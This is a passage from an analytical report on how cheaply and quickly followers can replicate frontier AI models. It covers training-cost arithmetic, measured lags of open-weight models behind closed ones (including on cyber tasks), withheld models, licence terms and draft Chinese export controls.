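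These projects therefore give outsiders a complete, working method that a university or a small government could afford. They don't yet offer most customers a substitute for the best closed models. A group that wanted to build one could start from their code and data, but it would need far more money, and some of the methods might not work as well in a much larger training run.

### Training spread over many sites

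If scattered machines could train a large model together, rebuilders wouldn't need a single huge cluster. This is difficult because ordinary training requires frequent communication. Each chip or group of chips works on part of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and shares the result with the others after every step.

For a model with 10 billion weights stored at two bytes each, sharing the changes from a training step means sending about 20 gigabytes. This takes moments inside a data centre but 160 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection, while the step itself may take only a few seconds. Researchers have largely solved this problem for small models by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results.

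In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The rule of thumb gives about 6 × 10²² operations, less than 1/8,000 of the number for Grok 4. Stanley (2025), in *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, quotes the AI commentator Nathan Labenz, who was more hopeful. Labenz thought a well-organised group with scattered machines could probably train a model as good as recent frontier ones. Stanley, an ACLU analyst, presents this as one expert's opinion and gives no measurements.

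Frontier models are much harder to spread across sites. At two bytes per weight, a model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up 5.6 terabytes, and sending it once over the same connection would take more than 12 hours. In the simplest version of the method, every site also has to hold the whole model, which would require more than 230 gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, before counting the extra memory that training needs. So Howard's idea of pooling volunteers' gaming computers looks unpromising at this scale, though several universities or companies with their own clusters might manage it.

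Spreading the work out also doesn't reduce the computing somebody has to pay for. Its main benefit is political, because a coalition could train a model without asking one large cloud company for tens of thousands of chips in one place.

Starting from released weights saves much more, because pre-training is still the most expensive stage of training. A group that used someone else's base model could pay only for post-training. Stanley reports that leading developers' costs for this stage had reached tens of millions of dollars by 2025.

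### The arithmetic of following

A rebuilder can spend less than the leader does today by aiming to match what the leader's model could do some months ago. The leader's training runs were smaller then, and training methods have since become more efficient.

Suppose the leader now spends *C* dollars on a training run, and its spending per run grows *m*-fold a year. *L* years ago, it spent *C*/*m*ᴸ. If the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls *k*-fold a year, then reaching that older level today costs:

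*C* × (*mk*)⁻ᴸ

With *m* = 2.5 and *k* = 3, a follower four months behind needs about 51% of the leader's current spending, and one a year behind needs about 13%. Both *m* and *k* now look too low.

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that *m*, the yearly growth factor, has been 2.4 since 2016. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives 3.5. Poleg's figure of a tenfold rise since GPT-4 suggests only about a doubling each year. The growth isn't steady either, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains.

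The estimates of *k* are much further apart. Most cover only software, meaning the factor by which better algorithms and data cut the computing needed for a given capability each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates between about 3 and 4, including Amodei's guess of 4. Epoch AI's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about 10, but its individual results run from 2 to 400, and the paper describes its method as quite unreliable.

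Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, came closer to measuring what a follower needs by tracking the least computing used to train a model at each level of capability. Between 2023 and 2025, that amount fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging and about 60-fold by another. A critic replied that the results were too sensitive to small choices in the analysis, and that later models may score well because their developers tuned them to the tests. Scher expects an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with a range from 2 to 200.

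Chip performance per dollar also rises by a factor of 1.49 each year, according to Epoch AI, so *k* in dollars is the software gain multiplied by 1.49. The table uses *m* = 3.5.

| Annual software gain | *k* in dollars | Four months behind | Seven months behind | One year behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 3.0 | 46% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 (Amodei's guess) | 6.0 | 36% | 17% | 5% |
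| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 14.9 | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| 20 (Scher's expectation) | 29.8 | 21% | 7% | 1% |
| 60 (Scher's higher measurement) | 89.4 | 15% | 3.5% | 0.3% |

By Epoch AI's best guess, if the leader's training run costs $400 million, a follower could match the model the leader had a year earlier with a run costing about $8 million. To stay only four months behind, the follower would need a run costing about $107 million. If final runs made up the same share of its research computing spending as they did at MiniMax or Z.ai, it would spend between $470 million and $870 million on research computing in total, excluding salaries.

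The table may make rebuilding look easier for small followers than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some of the most important improvements increase efficiency more in larger runs. In its experiments, the transformer design that modern language models use was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny run, and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times as much computing. A follower with a modest budget would therefore get less than the full value of *k*. But these experiments were far smaller than any commercial run, so the pattern may not hold at the frontier.

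### Why followers seem to spend less than this

Followers with public accounts spent less than the table suggests. The final training runs of MiniMax and Z.ai cost about 6% of what OpenAI's cost in 2024. If the two companies were about four months behind, as the best open-weight models are on average, Epoch AI's best guess for software gains implies 27%. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and another developer often had the best open-weight model. But R1 fits the pattern, since it used about 10% of o1's computing after four months, and the same arithmetic predicts that reduction only after seven.

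Published methods explain part of this, but probably not much. Epoch AI argues that the leaders also get ideas from other companies, by reading papers from firms such as DeepSeek and hiring their rivals' staff. Copying also takes time. To stay four months behind, a follower that waits for a launch and then trains for three months would have only one month to work out what the leader did. It therefore has to run its own research alongside the leader's, which may be why MiniMax and Z.ai still use most of their research computing for work other than final training runs.

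Followers may also be more efficient. DeepSeek has devised several methods that other developers now use, and a company short of chips has good reason to try risky ideas that might greatly reduce how many it needs. But the leaders pay more, can run more experiments, and invented the transformer and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI thinks the leaders probably innovate faster than the smaller companies.

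Distillation looks more important, because it helps followers much more than leaders. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that it can cut the computing needed for broad capabilities several-fold, which by itself could cover most of the gap between 27% and 6%. The reduction is larger on narrow tests. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a much smaller model with 32 billion weights, the smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. A distilled model with 1.5 billion weights scored only 28.9%, so there are limits to how far the method can shrink a model.

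The remaining possibility is that the followers are further behind than their test scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about four months on general capability but six to seven months on cybersecurity. With a seven-month lag and a software gain of 20, the expected cost is 7% of the leader's spending, close to what MiniMax and Z.ai seem to have paid. Scher's rate already includes the benefits of distillation from the leaders' models, so distillation and a longer lag are together enough to explain the figures, even if the followers are not unusually efficient.

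Rebuilding is a weaker check on developers than low training costs suggest, because some followers rely on distilling the leader's models. If the leader cut off access to its newest model, or kept its best one for internal use, those followers would have to pay closer to the full price or fall further behind.

### What it costs to run a released model

A fork needs no new training run, but someone has to pay for the chips to run it. Vast.ai, which rents out chips, says one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run Kimi K3. GMI Cloud rents Nvidia's H200 chips for $2.60 an hour each, so the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for a production service would cost about $4,000 a day, or $1.5 million a year.

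Suppose a hospital drafts 1,000 letters a day, each using 10,000 input tokens of patient records and 2,000 output tokens. Moonshot's own service charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, so the hospital would pay $60 a day. About 67 hospitals of that size would have to share the 64 chips before renting them became cheaper than using Moonshot's service.

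A hospital that wants its own copy can choose a smaller model. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on a single server scores ten points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests, and the best that runs on a single chip scores 23 points below. Cost is still developers' most common complaint. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, while 17% said the models weren't good enough.

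These prices can change quickly. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report that chip performance on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model improved a hundredfold within 26 days of its release, as engineers improved the software. Over a longer period, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the cost of getting a given test score from an AI model has fallen 13-fold a year. Chip rents, however, have risen in 2026. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* reports that short-term prices have risen more than 40% since February.

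A company with many customers can afford to run a fork. OpenAI's 2025 figures imply about 900 H100s per million users. At GMI Cloud's price of $2 an hour for each H100, serving a million people would cost about $16 million a year, or $16 per person. Few hospitals could justify a private copy of the largest open model, but a hosting company could serve many hospitals and charge each one very little.

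## How far replicas trail the frontier

The cost of following a frontier developer depends on how far behind the follower is willing to be. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of capability and a replica reaching it. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about two to ten months because researchers use different tests and different start and end dates. Nearly all the estimates are for open-weight models.

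### Looking back from an open model's score

The usual measure of lag is the time between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that scored at least as well on some test. In June 2026, for example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) paired Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. The lag of 3.4 months meant that GLM-5.2 was about as good as a closed model of that age. By then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60, and nobody could know how long an open model would take to match that score until one did.

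The lag also keeps growing after an open model comes out. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a version of the index that puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after the closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, while the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

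The lag on release day is shorter than the average lag, because the lag grows until the next release. If a leading open model comes out every four months, and each is two months behind when it appears, the lag climbs from two months to six before the next release and averages four. Someone who suddenly needs a replica can't choose the day, so the average is a better guide than the lag on release day.

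### General tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Using it, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in scores averaged 7 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. At times there was no gap. For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

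For its next estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points.

"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Epoch AI repeatedly redrew its test results at random and recalculated the scores, and it counted an open model as having caught up if that model came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag would have been six months. The 8-point gap fits this stricter figure better, since Epoch AI also found that the closed frontier had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

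### Public tests, private tests and ordinary work

Open models trail closed models by more on tests whose questions are secret. A 2026 comparison covered 17 tests, eight of them private. It measured the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open model doing the same, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private tests and four to six on the public ones.

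The most likely reason is that developers of open models train their models more specifically for the public tests. A developer that can read a test's questions can write thousands of similar practice tasks, which raises the score more than general ability. The questions and answers may also end up in the training data by accident. Both can happen with closed models too, but Epoch AI thinks they may happen more with open ones.

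The private results may overstate the lag, though. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open models through outside hosts that promise not to store prompts, and a host that sets up a model badly can lower its score. Closed developers may also have had some exposure to the questions in a few of the "private" tests.

Ordinary work is harder to measure, but the available evidence suggests a longer lag than public tests do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 might beat Claude Fable 5 on the tests they chose, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it. Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from the organisation's own work, each with roughly the instructions a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*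 that no model could reliably do the work. Closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those.

The lag also varies by kind of task. Mozilla rates Kimi K3 as equal to or better than closed models at building websites, but Fable 5 led it by 92 Elo points on a test of professional office work. On the usual Elo scale, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several facts in a million-token text, while DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Epoch AI found that open models were about seven months behind on a test of following furniture assembly from photographs.

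Someone who can afford only one consumer graphics card is further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on such a card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier.

### Cybersecurity

Researchers have measured the lag in cybersecurity more often than in any other field, because defenders can use it to estimate how long they have before everyone can download models with abilities that only closed models have today. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index built from cybersecurity tests. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The leading closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

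*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American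 models.

Lyptus Research measured how long tasks would take a human expert, then used those times to measure how long a task each AI model could manage. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the results for 291 tasks. Open models were 5.7 months behind closed ones. The task length that leading models could manage was doubling every 5.7 months, so the closed models could manage tasks about twice as long as the open models could.

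Increasing the token budget for each attempt made a bigger difference than the gap between open and closed models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. If open models gain as much from a larger budget, an open model with a large budget could outperform the best closed model with a small one.

### Is the lag growing?

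METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures general ability in a similar way. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data and found that open models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. By its estimate, the time horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. In 4.4 months it therefore grows by a factor of:

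2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model 4.4 months behind it would have a time horizon of about seven hours.

Mozilla also estimates that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. If both trends continued, the ratio after *t* months would be:

1.74 × 2^(*t*/5.5 − *t*/3.9)

The ratio would fall to 1.28 after six months and 0.94 after a year, so open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. This is hard to believe, because a follower can grow faster than the leader while copying it but has nobody left to copy once it draws level. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, and small errors in the two rates change the result a lot. If the rates were swapped, with closed models doubling every 3.9 months and open ones every 5.5, the ratio would grow to about 3.2 in a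 year. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Other comparisons over time differ on whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time roughly halved from each era to the next.

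| Comparison | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | 3.5 months (January 2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 6 to 10 months (open models released January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026) |
| Cloutier and colleagues, time to match the first closed model of an era | 8.5 months (reasoning models, from September 2024) | 4.8 or 6 months (agents, from late 2025) |
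| Raschka, lag on release day | 130 days (DeepSeek R1) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |

The rise in Epoch AI's figures is well within the margin of error, and Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates. The shorter figure for the era of agents depends on treating Claude Opus 4.5 as the model to match. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out within weeks of Claude Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests. Contrary to most of the table, the comparison of 17 tests found that the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown since, on both public and private tests.

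R1's measured lag also depends heavily on the choice of tests. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind OpenAI's first reasoning model. On the harder tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, the original R1 scored 12 points lower than OpenAI's model. DeepSeek closed that gap only with an updated version in May 2025, more than eight months after OpenAI's release.

Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) shows the risk of extending such trends. In June 2026 the company drew a line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index, and the line reached zero around 3 December. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

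The lag in months shows little sign of steadily growing or shrinking. It drops when a good open model comes out and then rises until the next one. A customer who wants to leave an overpriced or unreliable supplier can tolerate a lag of a few months for most work, as long as somebody keeps publishing the weights of good models.

### Models that developers hold back

All these measurements count from the day a closed developer releases a model, but the developer has had the model for some time by then. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Safety tests take up part of such a delay, and a shortage of chips or a wish to surprise competitors may lengthen it. A constant delay would make every estimate too short but wouldn't affect the trend.

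Claude Mythos Preview made the delay much more visible. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but restricted access to it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing. AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. In October, six months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, still below Mythos Preview's 165.

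The lag between a closed model and open ones can't be calculated until an open model matches the closed one. No open model had matched Mythos Preview in cybersecurity by then, so the lag was known only to be more than six months. Epoch AI's general index can miss withheld models because it includes only models with enough results on public tests. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the lag may be too low.

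By a rough calculation, the delay before public release can add almost four months to the lag. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. If Mythos already had roughly that ability in February, outsiders had to wait 289 days, or about nine and a half months, to download an equivalent.

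Anthropic may have improved the model a good deal before the launch, so 289 days could overstate the lag. Amazon presumably had Ergo for a while before publishing it, and the two companies' private models may have been closer than their public ones. But that wouldn't help customers, who have to wait for publication. Chinese developers were much faster than Amazon.

Withholding a model also slows the followers. They can't query the model to distil it, and they may not know which of its abilities are worth copying. Restricted access reveals a little more, because partners can talk about what they have seen. Google's delay in October was much shorter. It gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later.

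In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly stated that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods. Outsiders comparing released models, as Raschka did that same week, couldn't include this ability in their scores.

The announcement doesn't show how far behind the open models were, since nobody has reported testing one on the same problem with the same budget. The announcement also suggests that neither company was far ahead of the other. A developer could have an ability that nobody else has for longer than the public lag of three or four months, though what it could do with that ability is a separate question.

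### If AI speeds up AI research

Replicas that stay a constant number of months behind the frontier can still fall further behind in capability. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes public models' growing ability to do this work, which METR is finding harder to measure. If a better model helps its developer build the next one sooner, progress speeds up, and the same lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability.

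The table illustrates this with Mozilla's estimates. It holds the lag at 4.4 months and assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. Only the first doubling time comes from data.

| Time for the time horizon to double | Closed model's time horizon as a multiple of the open model's |
|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 4.6 |
| 1 month | 21 |

In the last row, the best closed model could do a month of work when the best open model could do only a day or two. The open model would still be as good as the closed model was 4.4 months earlier, so a customer might not mind the gap. Someone competing with the closed model's developer, or trying to resist it, would be much worse off.

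But if AI speeds up research for everyone, followers should also copy faster. If everything happened three times as fast, the lag would fall from 4.4 months to about 1.5, and the ratio would stay at 1.7. So the worry depends on leaders speeding up more than followers.

The leading developer can use its unreleased models for research, while followers must use open models or whatever the leader sells. The leader usually also has more chips for running thousands of AI researchers at once. It can also stop its public models from helping competitors, as Anthropic did when it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. A leader that gained even a small advantage in these ways could use it to gain a larger one.

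The usual reply is that ideas spread. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one developer makes a discovery and deploys the result, and the others work out how to repeat it. "Nothing stays secret forever", they write, especially when followers can distil the model. Researchers also publish papers and change employers. Followers' own AI systems could help them rebuild a method from a paper or a few hints, which is probably easier than inventing it. But these routes work best when the leader releases its models, and rivals can't hire away AI systems that do research.

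A shortage of computing power may also keep the leader from pulling away. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking and programming and the other half to waiting for experiments to run. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long, so research is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the thinking and programming took no time, research would be only twice as fast. In Mozilla's terms, the 1.8-fold speedup would cut the doubling time from 5.5 months to about three and raise the ratio from 1.7 to 2.7. If AI sped up the whole process tenfold, including the experiments, the ratio would be 256.

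Computing power limits followers too, and they have less of it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, where most of the best open-weight models come from. If experiments are the bottleneck, the developer that can run the most has the advantage. Better AI researchers might also design experiments that need fewer chips, which would weaken the limit for everyone.

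The closed frontier seems to have sped up in 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, the top score rose from 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April to 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, nearly twice the earlier pace of 14 points a year. However, Epoch AI revises its scores as results come in, and o3's score rose by three points between two of its published lists. A four-month lag amounts to about 5 points at the earlier pace and about 9 at the April-to-November pace.

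AI-assisted research may be part of the explanation, but so may extra chips, new training methods and the release of models that developers had been holding back. The followers' lag, measured in months, doesn't seem to have grown, since Raschka's figure was 93 days in December, compared with Epoch AI's four months in the spring. Half a year of scores from released models is too little to tell whether the leaders' advantage has begun to widen. Any early lead from AI-assisted research would also appear first in models that developers use internally, which outside testers seldom see.

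## Who supplies the replicas and who can stop them

A lag of a few months is tolerable only while someone keeps publishing good model weights. About ten companies publish nearly all of the strongest open weights, and their commercial or political reasons for doing so could change.

### The suppliers and their reasons

Four Chinese companies, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish most of the best open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated that more than 20 Chinese models would have been better than the best Western one without two new American models, Muse Spark Open from Meta and Beam, the first model from the start-up Reflection AI. Amazon and Nvidia also publish weights, and Europe's best-known supplier is the French company Mistral.

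AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models are becoming more popular with American companies because they cost less than OpenAI's and Anthropic's and perform well enough. Publishing the weights also helps attract foreign customers who don't want to send their data to China. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers. Alibaba may earn nothing directly from that, but a popular model can bring customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their own models and may hope to gain customers the same way.

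In his Harvard lecture, Lambert mentions the old business strategy of commoditising your complements. A company profits when the things people buy alongside its product become cheap, as a carmaker does when petrol is cheap. Nvidia and Amazon can gain from free models this way, but Reflection and Mistral have much less to sell besides their models. CFG, a European think tank, notes in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* that Mistral publishes some models and keeps others proprietary. It estimates that Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

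### Meta's move to closed models and back

Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) says the Llama models gave Meta influence over the industry, while rivals earned more by selling access to theirs. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes as the company's first AI model without open weights.

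Meta changed course again in August. Five days after launching Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model, the company promised to publish its weights, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Meta also released Muse Glimmer, a small model for laptops, under a standard open-source licence. In an essay published the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. According to Fortune, he also presented American open models as critical to challenging Chinese ones and asked Washington for support. Patience, an industry analyst, sees the change mainly as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control.

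Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow within a few weeks, but they took more than nine. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced them on 15 October, after Meta had launched a much stronger model, Muse Wonder. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Lambert thinks the open model is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, although Meta had already moved on to version 1.3.

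Customers who were counting on Meta in March 2026 would therefore have waited until October for its next large open model, which was well behind Meta's best. Meta's record also suggests that companies have more reason to keep their models closed once they catch up with the leaders. A company that trails loses little by publishing its weights, because few people pay much for second-best models. Once it catches up, it has a product worth selling. Moonshot is a partial exception, since it published Kimi K3 when the model nearly matched the closed leaders on some tests, though it also tightened its licence.

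Safety worries can also interrupt supply. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Z.ai eventually published the weights, but it might withhold those of a more dangerous model.

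### Licences

A licence can keep large companies from building a business on a model, even though it can't stop people from downloading the file. When Moonshot published its K2 model in July 2025, it required only that very large commercial products display the model's name. The K3 licence went further. According to *27th July 2026* (Willison, 2026), a company that hosts the model for others needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

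Other developers have set different conditions. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives the terms of that model's licence, and Lambert's two pieces cover the licences used by Meta and by MiniMax, another Chinese developer.

| Model | Who needs the developer's approval | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Very large products must display "Kimi K3" |
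| MiniMax M3 | Companies with revenue above $20 million a year | Rules on acceptable use |
| Muse Spark Open | Companies with revenue above $20 million a month | "Built with Muse" label and rules on acceptable use; the terms also cover the model's outputs |
| GLM-5.3 | Hosting businesses with revenue above $10 billion in 12 months | None of note |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash | Nobody | Keep the copyright notice |

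The K3 licence lets a hospital run its own copy to draft letters without Moonshot's permission, but a company that sells access to hundreds of hospitals probably needs it. Since few hospitals can afford a private copy of so large a model, the licence gives Moonshot some control over the hosts that most of them would depend on. It also makes hosting K3 less like the hit-and-run entry that Baumol described, because a sizeable newcomer has to negotiate first.

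Prices give some indication of what this is worth to Moonshot. On the day the weights came out, Willison found seven providers selling K3, most of them at exactly Moonshot's price. Hosts that compete freely would normally undercut one another. Lambert says developers use revenue thresholds to get a share of what hosts earn, and such payments would limit how far prices could fall. But one day's prices are weak evidence, and K3 is expensive to run, which could also keep prices up.

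Z.ai's threshold affects only very large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They must pass a security review before any commercial use of GLM-5.3, and Z.ai decides what the review covers and how it works. Z.ai could therefore keep the model off the largest clouds without restricting smaller hosts.

It is unclear how enforceable these terms are. Lambert notes that courts haven't tested many of them, and he expects Meta to pursue only the worst violations. According to CFG, people allegedly used earlier Meta models for military purposes that the licence prohibited. Licences mostly restrain companies with lawyers and reputations, including the hosts that ordinary customers need, and do little to stop criminals. But they may also help the supply of replicas, because a developer that earns money from hosts can better afford to train and publish its next model.

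Changes to terms usually affect future models. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 has no clause for withdrawing permission from people who already have the weights, but it doesn't describe the permission as irrevocable.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 of them are in AI, including technologies for large models, AI agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as AI-written malicious code, and wasn't targeting any country.

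China bars companies from exporting prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists 14 additions to the prohibited category and 26 to the restricted one. The new prohibitions include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or core government work. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering software vulnerabilities.

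The draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could continue to circulate. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the ministry promised simplified licensing for new open-source exports and said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. If Z.ai's next model contained a restricted technology, however, it would still need a licence, so officials would apparently have a chance to refuse before the weights went abroad.

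The controls would not cover access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. A Chinese developer would therefore need approval to give foreigners the weights of a restricted model, but not to sell them use of it. Customers worried about dependence would rather have the weights, since only the weights let them keep using the model without the developer.

Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November. It isn't clear whether the ministries have since adopted it, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day it appeared. Final rules could take effect with little warning. The same ministries' *Announcement on Adjusting the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) put the previous revision into force on the day they published it.

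The bigger concern is that the Chinese government has authority over all four leading suppliers. Suppose, using invented figures, that each company has an independent 20% chance of ending its open releases within a year. The chance that all four do so is only 0.16%. If there is also a 5% chance that Beijing orders them all to stop, the chance of losing all four rises to about 5.2%. Four suppliers in one country therefore offer less security than one would expect from their number.

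Beijing has reasons not to give such an order, since free models win Chinese companies influence and customers abroad. It seems more likely to hold back particular models. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

### American measures

Washington can pressure the Chinese developers, the American companies that host their models, or the customers. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against any Chinese AI company found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation. By late November, according to AsiaOne, Washington had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company.

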